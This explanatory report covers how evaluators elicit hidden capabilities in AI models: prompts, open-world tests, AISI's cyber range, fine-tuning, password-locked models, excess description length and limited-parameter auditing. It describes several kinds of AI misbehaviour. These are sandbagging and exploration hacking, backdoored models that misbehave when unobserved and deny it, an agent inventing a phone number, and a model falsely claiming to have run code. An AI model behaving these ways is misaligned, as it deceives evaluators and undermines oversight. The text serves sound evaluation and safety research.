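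METR found that OpenAI's post-training, including fine-tuning, raised the agents' performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's own changes to prompts and tools added less, and that gain was not statistically significant. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes METR's elicitation effects as much larger than the differences between model versions, but the 26-point gain was only comparable to one such difference, and it came from OpenAI's training, not from a tester's prompts.

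METR suggested that it may be hard to increase a model's dangerous capabilities dramatically once its developer has fine-tuned it competently. The experiment supports this only weakly, because a gain that misses statistical significance may still be real. METR also said it hoped to compare its agents with stronger ones. It had trouble finding stronger agents because several published designs rely on submitting an answer, receiving feedback and trying again, which METR's tasks did not allow.

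Later evidence is mixed on how much these methods help. A comment on the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* says that on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, Claude 4 Opus scored 67% with only a command line and 74% with a fuller setup, which is a modest gap. But the agents that learned another model's preferences doubled their scores, and o1 was still improving when METR's access ended.

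One explanation is that developers now train models heavily on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, which elicits much of their ability in advance. Testers' prompts and tools would then improve results only a little on SWE-bench, and more on unfamiliar or messy tasks. The explanation fits these cases, but they are few and involve different models and measures. It isn't safe to assume that the elicitation gap measured on one test applies to another.

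### Small, open-ended tests

The full procedure is expensive, and a benchmark with hundreds of tasks leaves little money for each one. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for concentrating on a few long, realistic tasks instead. A tester needs a large sample to estimate average performance, but one well-resourced attempt, studied closely, may be a better way to find out whether a model can do something at all.

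Open-world evaluations typically take place in a real setting, involve days or weeks of human work, and cover one task or a few. People may help when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, and the results come mainly from reading the logs. An evaluation doesn't need all of these features to qualify. An experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, counts even though it ran in a closed environment. It cost about $20,000, too much to repeat hundreds of times.

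Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the program, sign it digitally, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable human intervention after it lost track of where certain credentials were stored. The run cost about $1,000. Development accounted for only $25 of that, and nearly all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The logs showed that the agent had given Apple an invented phone number and, without any prompting, had changed its approach to use fewer tokens.

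A benchmark of coding skill would have covered only the $25 part. Benchmarks can also overstate ability, because developers can train models on similar tasks and because test questions leak into training data. An open-world test is harder to prepare for, though an agent with internet access may find a ready-made solution.

One success in one attempt shows that the task is possible, but it rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests cannot cleanly rank models, since two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. They also note that human help can make an agent look more independent than it was. They recommend recording every intervention, releasing the logs, and reporting the cost along with pass@k or the success rate per dollar where possible. A single failure is much weaker evidence than a single success, because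 the tester has tried only one route.

### Which conditions must accompany a score

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) shows how much depends on the test conditions. It describes a test on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network that a model has to break into by itself). Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for models to find, and its defences were stronger.

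GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. An infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78%, so repeated attempts do not explain the result. That rate applies only under the test's conditions, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) details.

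| Condition | In the Zero Energy test | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Switched off | The public version may refuse or limit its help |
| Defenders | Automated controls, but no security team responding | The test gives no evidence that the models could avoid detection |
| Starting point | No login details, but a setup error gave extra access to internal systems | The models did not have to break in from outside |
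| Internet | Off | The models could not look up information or fetch tools |
| Network | Smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users | There were fewer ways in, but also less to search |

Time and money also belong in the list. The best of the 12 runs, which news reports led with, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

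The result therefore supports the claim that the Astra models can work their way through a small, well-secured network without human help, for a few hundred dollars, if they start with some internal access and no one is actively defending it. This still matters despite the setup error, because real attackers often gain a first foothold by other means, such as a stolen password. In the next version, AISI plans to test separately how models do when they start outside the network and when they start with a foothold.

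The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol support a weaker conclusion, because AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. AISI also calls the Astra results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes a test in every run may be capable of much more than the test required.

### Why the best models are getting harder to measure

Zero Energy took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Other evaluators have the same trouble. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length again means the time a skilled person needs. To calculate it, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* first estimates how long people take on each task, then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to that length. The time horizon is the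 length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is reliable only if the set includes tasks that the model often fails. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks, which reduced the upper end of its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that were eight hours or longer, and estimated the times for the rest.

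In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks take a lot of work to add. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks that take 40 hours would require 2,400 hours of skilled work, more than a year for one full-time employee. Models also improve while evaluators prepare the tests. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would roughly double in the five months it takes to build a test like Zero Energy.

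METR has added tasks that require judgment and whose answers no program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These low scores are harder to interpret than a failure at coding. Developers find it harder to train models on work that can't be checked automatically, so more of the ability may remain latent. Testers' methods are also weaker, because an expert has to read 100 evaluation designs to pick the best one, whereas a computer can pick the best of 100 programs by running tests.

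## Testing by further training

When new prompts and longer runs stop raising a score, a tester can train the model on the task. This does not depend on finding the right wording, because training shifts the weights towards the output the tester wants, whether the model was failing because it misread the question, refused, or copied the style of a poor answer. But training can also teach the model a new ability, so a gain from training is harder to interpret than one from a new prompt.

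### What the tester has to choose

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on demonstrations, which pair a task x with a good answer y. It adjusts the weights to raise the sum of log π(y|x) over the pairs, where π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer given the task. This is the pretraining objective applied only to the answers.

Reinforcement learning needs no model answers, only a way to score attempts. The model tries each task several times, and training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm, the push on each attempt depends on its advantage:

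advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one attempt in eight earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts on 85% of tasks. Training with rewards therefore suits a tester who can recognise good answers but not write them, if the model sometimes produces one.

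The test tasks must differ from the training tasks, or the score may measure only what the model memorized. How much they differ affects how to interpret the result. If training on algebra raises a model's geometry score, the algebra examples probably did not teach it the geometry.

The tester can also train all the weights or only a few. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to train only a few, leaves each large weight matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and thin matrices 64 numbers wide, LoRA trains about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves memory, but the model may score lower than it would after full training.

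### Password-locked models

If fine-tuning fails to raise a score, the method may have failed or the model may lack the capability. To tell which, researchers need a model that they know has a hidden capability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password, and measured how much of the hidden performance fine-tuning could recover without it.

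The researchers started with open models of about seven billion weights and gathered strong and weak answers to the same problems. The strong answers came from a strong model, usually the same open model after extra training on the task. The weak answers came from a weaker model, usually Pythia-1B, which has one billion weights. The researchers then trained the open model to give the strong answers when the password "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" stood at both ends of the prompt, and the weak answers otherwise. They put a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", in 80% of the other prompts so that the model had to learn the right one.

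| Task | Problems | Locked model | Source of demonstrations | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | GPT-4 | One to a few |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | GPT-4 | One to a few |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Reference explanations by GPT-4 | A few, but performance stayed below the full level |
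| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Answer key | A few hundred |

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more demonstrations because a single-letter answer gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

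Training in one area also unlocked others. After 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, the model recovered its performance on the other branches or levels. When the researchers locked a model on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of either helped with the other. Transfer between MMLU subjects was more uneven. Most of these results held when each area had its own password, although those models were less thoroughly locked initially. The training seems to have moved the model from imitating a weak writer to answering well in general, since it could not have taught each subject separately.

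The team then tried to unlock the models with rewards alone. In expert iteration, the model answered 640 problems, and the researchers trained it on the 64 best answers and repeated this 50 times. In iterated DPO (direct preference optimisation), the model wrote two answers to each of 1,100 problems and learned to prefer the correct one. Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining errors. They did worse on mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B hardly ever solves a competition problem, which left few successes to reinforce. Reinforcement learning could not unlock models trained to produce random tokens when locked. Starting with a few mediocre demonstrations often made reinforcement learning faster.

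Supervised training did not restore full performance when the demonstrations were poor. After training on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often far worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On the error-explaining task, even good demonstrations were not enough, probably because the strong model had learned its method through reinforcement learning and the reference explanations did not match that method. Training on the strong model's own answers brought performance very close to the full level.

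Capabilities hidden by these locks may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones, because the researchers added the locks by fine-tuning, and that training also showed the model good answers next to the password. In a small experiment with transformers of 18 million weights, models locked throughout their training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards. In a post about the work, Roger and Greenblatt add that a model deliberately hiding an ability might influence how it generalises from the demonstrations, which a password-locked model does not do.

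Later tests have extended the result to larger models without removing this doubt. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studied models that underperform on purpose, also had success with training on versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, but it too warns that password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) compared fine-tuning with a method that works on a model's internal activations, using eleven password-locked models.

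### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers know that a password-locked model had the ability before further training. They don't know this about an ordinary model, and they disagree about how to interpret a gain from reinforcement learning. A high score after training is evidence about the original model if the training only makes existing solutions more frequent, but it may describe only the trained model if the training can build new abilities.

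Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the first view. They compared open models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, using pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, for k up to 1,024. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

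Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models could solve, those with success rates below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the team checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on the written reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k, so demonstrations from a better model can add abilities even if reinforcement learning does not.

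Some experiments support this account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. The original model solved each of them within 64 attempts. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a model with 1.5 billion weights to do arithmetic in an invented notation. Some problems required finding the result of a series of steps, which is easiest working forwards, and others required finding the starting number, which is easiest working backwards. Models that had seen only one of the two methods made essentially no progress on the other kind of problem during reinforcement learning. A model that had seen both methods, assigned to problems at random, learned to match the method to the problem and got at least 95% right. The researchers saw no new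 method appear.

One reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), proposes counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. This matters in mathematics, where a model can reach the right number by luck. But Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in code, where the stricter measure matters less because passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

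A better objection is that a falling total can hide new successes. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from the fact that training usually gives a model only eight attempts per problem. If one of them succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already

1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1 − 10^−15

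Once a model can solve a problem within 256 attempts, more training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it solves fewer other problems. Researchers tracked the problems that a model with seven billion weights had failed to solve in 256 attempts. During ordinary training, the model became able to solve some of them, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

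The falling total is therefore poor evidence against new abilities, but this result is only modest evidence for them. A problem that the model solves 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, so some of the "new" successes may be on problems the model could already solve occasionally. The team's full method, which concentrates training on unsolved problems, changed pass@256 by less than half a point on three of four benchmarks and raised it by ten points on the fourth, a competition with only 30 problems.

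The clearest case of a new ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which turned Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players sort robots, into a programming puzzle with an invented syntax. On one family of puzzles, a model with four billion weights solved none of 100 test problems, with 128 attempts at each. Given 12,800 failures and no successes, its average success rate was below about 0.02%, with 95% confidence.

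Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues began instead by giving partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Progress stalled after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions, but the model had improved enough to succeed occasionally. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. They also cite an earlier project, ProRL, in which a model trained with reinforcement learning solved letter puzzles that the base model did badly on.

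Many of the reported new abilities are combinations of old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that models gain new skills during reinforcement learning by combining skills they already have. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second depended on the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A model with four billion parameters scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on single problems. Training on each skill separately may not be enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and they scored near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

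*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that brings the two sides closer. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time, it will complete the solution 0.08% of the time, and 256 attempts will probably all fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will complete the solution 36% of the time. Training has only made existing steps more reliable, yet the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. An evaluator who cares about what the model can achieve should count this as a new ability, though a researcher looking for new kinds of reasoning might not.

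Scale also matters, and most of these experiments used small models. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion weights and tracked the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. That share rose early in training and then levelled off, while the single-attempt score kept climbing. They conclude that reinforcement learning first uncovers dormant abilities and then makes them reliable, within limits set by pretraining. The early rise contradicts the idea that reinforcement learning only shrinks the range of problems a model can solve. But the experiment can't show whether training uncovered those abilities or built them, because both would produce the same curve.

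The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes success more frequent on familiar problems that the base model sometimes solves. It can also add abilities when the tasks are just beyond what the model can do and the rewards can guide it towards solving them. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found similar results in a controlled experiment. Pass@128 improved only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the training tasks were hard but not out of reach.

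To settle the matter, researchers would need a large model whose pretraining data they fully control, and tasks that can't be solved by guessing. They would sample the base model, with good prompts, until it had used as much computing power as the reinforcement learning would. The budget must be fixed because a language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce any solution. If the trained model reliably solved new problems of a kind that the base model had never solved, the training would have added an ability for an evaluator's purposes. If the base model had solved nearly all the problems, the training would only have made success more frequent. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* comes close to this test, using an artificial symbol-rewriting task and known pretraining data. Its trained model solved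 problems that the pretrained one rarely solved even with far more attempts. Nobody has yet reported the same test on a large general model.

### Signs that the training fell short

If a tester has used too few examples, the score will still rise when more are added. On MMLU, stopping at four examples would have missed much of the hidden performance. Plotting the score at 4, 16, 64 and 256 examples shows whether it has levelled off.

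A flat curve can also mean that the demonstrations are worse than the model's own best method. More examples of the same kind don't help then, but better ones do, as happened with the error explanations. If the score levels off only slightly above the demonstrator's own, the tester should suspect the demonstrations before the model. Reinforcement learning from that point may raise the score further.

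A model that has overfit does better on the training tasks than on fresh ones. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77% after the fifth pass through the data, while success on separate problems stayed at about 72%. As with choosing a prompt, the tester should pick the stopping point on one fresh set of problems and report the score on another. Greenblatt and colleagues chose the number of passes using the same problems on which they reported results, which probably made their scores slightly too high.

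When the model never earns a reward, the reward curve stays flat at zero. Before concluding that the model lacks the ability, the tester can give partial credit, start with easier tasks or supply a few demonstrations. A curve just above zero is a reason to keep training, since the Manufactoria model spent hundreds of steps there before it improved. A model that deliberately avoids good answers would also produce a flat curve. Roger and Greenblatt call this exploration hacking, and it works because training can't reinforce an answer that the model never gives.

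## Telling a capability that was drawn out from one that was taught

Suppose a model fails a chemistry test, a tester fine-tunes it on 500 worked answers, and it then passes a new version of the test. The training may have brought out knowledge the model already had or taught it something new.

Researchers have tried to tell the two cases apart by measuring how much training had to add. Some count the bits of information the model absorbs, and others count the weights that have to change.

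### Counting the bits a model absorbs

Donoway and colleagues count bits with excess description length (EDL), a quantity they derive from data compression. If a model assigns probability p to an example's correct label, a suitable code can send that label in −log₂ p bits. A label with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one with a probability of 93% takes about 0.1 bits. This length is the model's cross-entropy loss on the example, measured in bits.

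Suppose Alice has a set of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Both have the same model and the same training program. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob, who decodes it using his copy. Both then train their copies on that answer in the same way, so the copies stay identical. They repeat this for each remaining question, and by the end Bob has the trained model, although Alice never sent him any weights.

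The total number of bits that Alice sends is the sum of the model's losses, each measured just before the model trains on that example. Some of those bits have no lasting use, because even the final model can't predict every answer. If its average loss on fresh test questions is L, it would still need about nL bits to encode n new answers. Subtracting this remainder gives the EDL:

EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final test loss)

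The sum counts each of the n training examples only once, on the first pass, even if training continues for several passes.

Suppose two models are trained on 1,000 yes/no questions, and both start with a loss of 1 bit, the loss from guessing, and end with a loss of 0.1. The first model's loss drops to 0.1 after ten examples, so it absorbs 0.9 bits from each of those ten and nothing afterwards. The second model improves steadily over the whole dataset, so its loss averages 0.55, which is 0.45 above the final value.

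| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sending the 1,000 training labels | 109 bits | 550 bits |
| Cost of 1,000 new labels after training | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| EDL | 9 bits | 450 bits |

The first model absorbed nine bits and now saves 0.9 bits on every later question. Nine bits is little more than a computer uses to store one letter and far too little to describe a skill, so nearly everything the model needed must already have been in its weights.

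A single example can be enough if the model only has to select among abilities it already has. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reasonably answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". It can already produce all three, and one example shows which kind of answer the tester wants. Even a yes/no label can carry more than one bit if it is surprising. If a learner considers eight rules equally likely and only one of them predicts "yes" for a question, then "yes" has a probability of 1/8. Seeing that label gives the learner three bits of information and eliminates the other seven rules.

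A single EDL figure is hard to interpret, because some tasks need more bits than others. Testers can therefore train on datasets of increasing size and look at the EDL per example. For the first model in the table, this falls from 0.45 bits with 20 examples to 0.009 with 1,000. When a model has to learn a new skill, the figure may rise first. Donoway and colleagues show this with a task made up of K separate facts, each of which saves Δ bits once the model has seen it. After n randomly drawn examples, the expected EDL is about

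K × Δ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

With 100 facts of one bit each, the EDL per example is 0.05 bits after 10 examples, 0.30 after 179 and 0.10 after 1,000. At first, the model has been trained on so few of the facts that its test performance has hardly improved. By the end, most new examples repeat facts it has already learned.

### When the measure misleads

EDL cannot be negative on average if the training and test examples come from the same source, the test examples are independent of the training examples, and no training step raises the expected loss on new examples. Training for too long breaks the last condition by making the model worse at the task. For example, if the loss averages 1 bit over the first pass through 1,000 examples, and the model then memorises them so thoroughly that its test loss rises to 1.2 bits, the EDL is −200 bits. EDL can also be slightly negative by chance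 when the test set is small.

Random labels give an EDL of about zero. If the 1,000 labels are coin flips, each new one takes about one bit to encode, whatever the model has learned from earlier ones, and the test loss also stays at about one bit. The model may memorise every label, but this doesn't help it with new questions. Testers can use this as a check by shuffling the real labels and retraining. If some EDL remains, it comes from something other than the link between questions and answers, such as one label being more common than the other.

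The format of the answers causes a more serious problem. Suppose every example answer has the form "The answer is 42", but the model initially writes only the number. At first, the opening words might contribute 10 bits to the loss and the number 6. After a few examples the words contribute almost nothing, so the loss falls from 16 bits to about 6. A tester could mistake this quick improvement for elicitation, even though the model is no better at arithmetic. The EDL per example falls while the model picks up the format and may rise later as it learns the skill, so a tester who stops early sees only the fall. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

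EDL can also be small because a skill is rarely needed. A rule that saves one bit on 1% of the test questions lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits. A dangerous ability that matters on only a few unusual questions could therefore contribute almost nothing to the total. The tester has to measure those questions separately to avoid missing it.

EDL also depends on the training method. If smaller training steps meant the first model in the table needed 100 examples instead of ten, its EDL would be 90 bits, even though its starting weights would be the same. Testers can therefore compare EDL figures only if they keep the method constant. The definition covers only supervised fine-tuning so far, so testers can't yet use it to settle the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. Since EDL measures prediction, it doesn't distinguish a model that has understood a subject from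 one that has found a statistical shortcut.

### Experiments on EDL

*Bits That Count*, a companion study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measured EDL in real language models. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of a model's best performance.

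The experiments used Llama 3 models with one to eight billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, named after a dataset of simple children's stories. As the dataset grew, the EDL per token fell steadily for skills the researchers judged to be latent, but at first rose for skills they judged to be absent. Shuffling the labels brought the EDL close to zero, as the theory predicts.

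These patterns would prove little if the researchers had used them to decide which skills were latent. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers changed what a model knew in advance by teaching it multiplication, written with operator symbols, before measuring its EDL on a related task. The earlier training reduced the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation. Whether a task requires teaching or only elicitation can therefore depend on what the model has already learned.

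However, the researchers had added that skill by fine-tuning shortly before the measurement. A skill that a model picked up from scattered passages during pretraining may be harder to bring out, so it could need more bits and look partly taught.

The study also tested when small adapters, such as LoRA's thin matrices, start to do worse than full fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues report that this happens at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight when the training elicits a skill, and above 1 bit when it teaches one. For an adapter with 524,000 weights, that is roughly 5,000 to 50,000 bits for eliciting and more than about 500,000 for teaching. The researchers say the theoretical basis for these limits is still an open question. Until someone explains the limits, they are better suited to choosing the size of an adapter than to proving that a skill was latent.

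### How few weights have to change

Another way to limit what training can teach is to limit the number of weights it can change. In an earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and other colleagues trained only a randomly chosen set of weights and measured how much of the gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one this closed.

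Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the gap between the model's score before training and its score after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. For example, if a model scored 20% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, closing half of the gap would mean scoring 50%, and closing 95% would mean scoring 77%. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained weights and the share of the gap closed. The pattern held across kinds of task, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models, and when models had more computing time to answer.

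A weight stored in a common format takes 32 bits, so 100 weights can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. Anything else the model needed for its higher score must have come from the weights that didn't change. This argument is stronger than one based on the number of training examples, because it holds however much data the tester uses.

The experiment doesn't show that the whole gap was latent. The first half may have come mostly from learning the answer format, while the last few points required some new knowledge. At most, 10,000 weights can hold 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, which is enough for a fair number of facts. Trained weights rarely hold close to their maximum, so the true amounts are probably much smaller, but the experiment can't determine them.

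Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparsity May Be All You Need* that training randomly chosen weights can compete with LoRA when both methods train a similar number. Some weights must matter more than others, so a better selection might close the gap with even fewer. The 2025 figures are therefore upper limits on the number required.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. The program can call the model, whose own size isn't counted, but it must include everything used to adapt the model, such as a prompt, a few training examples or a compressed set of weight changes. No one can be sure of having found the shortest program, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit on the task's complexity.

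The study estimated this length for mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions, using three models. A few kilobytes were sometimes enough to make a pretrained model perform well, but strong performance often took megabytes or even gigabytes. After the developer had trained the model further, strong performance took less than a kilobyte.

Fine-tuning may do more than reveal a skill that pretraining put in place. If a pretrained model needs a gigabyte of additional program to do a task well, it is hard to call the skill latent, even though the model might need far more without pretraining. After the developer finishes training it, a short prompt may be enough. Anyone who calls a skill latent should therefore name the exact version of the model.

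### Training a few weights to find hidden behaviour

The same idea can help auditors look for behaviour that a model shows only in circumstances they haven't thought of. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested for what models tend to do rather than what they can do. They expected that when training can change only a few weights, a model would more easily learn a behaviour it already shows in some hidden context.

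An auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and trains the model on them, updating only a random fraction of the trainable weights, such as 5%, usually for 100 steps. For larger models, the trainable weights are those of a LoRA adapter. Another language model scores the trained model's replies to new prompts. The auditor repeats the process with all the trainable weights and divides the final score from the first run by the final score from the second. A ratio near 1 means training the small fraction brought out the behaviour almost as fully as training all the weights did. For comparison, the auditor runs the same test on a model thought not to have the behaviour, or tests the original model for behaviours it is thought not to have.

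Kane and colleagues first tried this on five altered versions of Qwen3-8B. Each behaved well unless its instructions indicated that nobody would review its replies. In that case one praised faulty reasoning, for instance, and another failed to warn users of obvious dangers. Each had a control model that behaved well in both situations. Ten kinds of prompt attack produced the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates in the altered models and the controls. But when the researchers trained 5% of the weights on examples that didn't include the triggering instruction, every altered model showed more of its hidden behaviour than its control did.

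If the fraction of weights is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn the behaviour and the difference disappears. For most of the behaviours, 3% to 10% worked best. The exception was a model that the researchers had trained to leave lists of tasks unfinished, for which 10% to 50% worked best. At 5%, none of the five altered models learned this behaviour well, including the one that already had it. Slow learning can therefore mean either that a behaviour is absent or that it is hard to learn.

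The method also worked on seven models that another group had given hidden behaviours and then trained not to admit to them. Kane and colleagues used examples that were only related to each behaviour. For a model sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and called for advanced models to be released quickly. The difference from the original Qwen3-14B was clearest at 10% to 20% of the adapter's weights. The team chose these seven models partly because their behaviour already differed clearly from the original's, so the result may not extend to subtler cases.

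They then tested behaviour that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation, while Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B do not. Training 15% to 25% of the adapter's weights brought out as much distress in Gemma as training all of them, but this was not true of the other two models. In another experiment on Gemma, training 5% of the weights was enough to bring out distress, while teaching it to answer in Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence, took at least 25%. The fraction needed to bring out distress in Gemma differed between the two experiments, which suggests that auditors should try several fractions instead of relying on one.

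The last test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run any. At 5% of the weights, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both comparison behaviours, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs.

### The prompt search behind the Qwen test

Kane and colleagues knew which of the three behaviours to expect from a large prompt search. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) looked for single prompts that make six open-weight models behave unexpectedly. One of their two methods used access to the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a chosen behaviour, while the other wrote and tested prompts in bulk.

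Another model judged each reply using a list of yes/no questions. Automated searches tend to find gaps in such lists, and an early version counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm. People therefore checked the judge's decisions over several rounds, and an AI agent revised the questions until the judge and the people consistently agreed.

The search found more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. The researchers sampled many replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurred. Some appeared in only 1% of replies, and others appeared consistently.

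For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the search found prompts that led to false claims of running code, but none that led to angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs. The fine-tuning results match this, which is encouraging, but a failed search doesn't prove that a behaviour is absent. The two comparison behaviours may also be harder to learn for other reasons. A false report of running code can read much like an ordinary helpful reply, while an angry outburst is very different from the model's usual tone. A stronger test would use comparison behaviours that an unaffected model learns just as easily.

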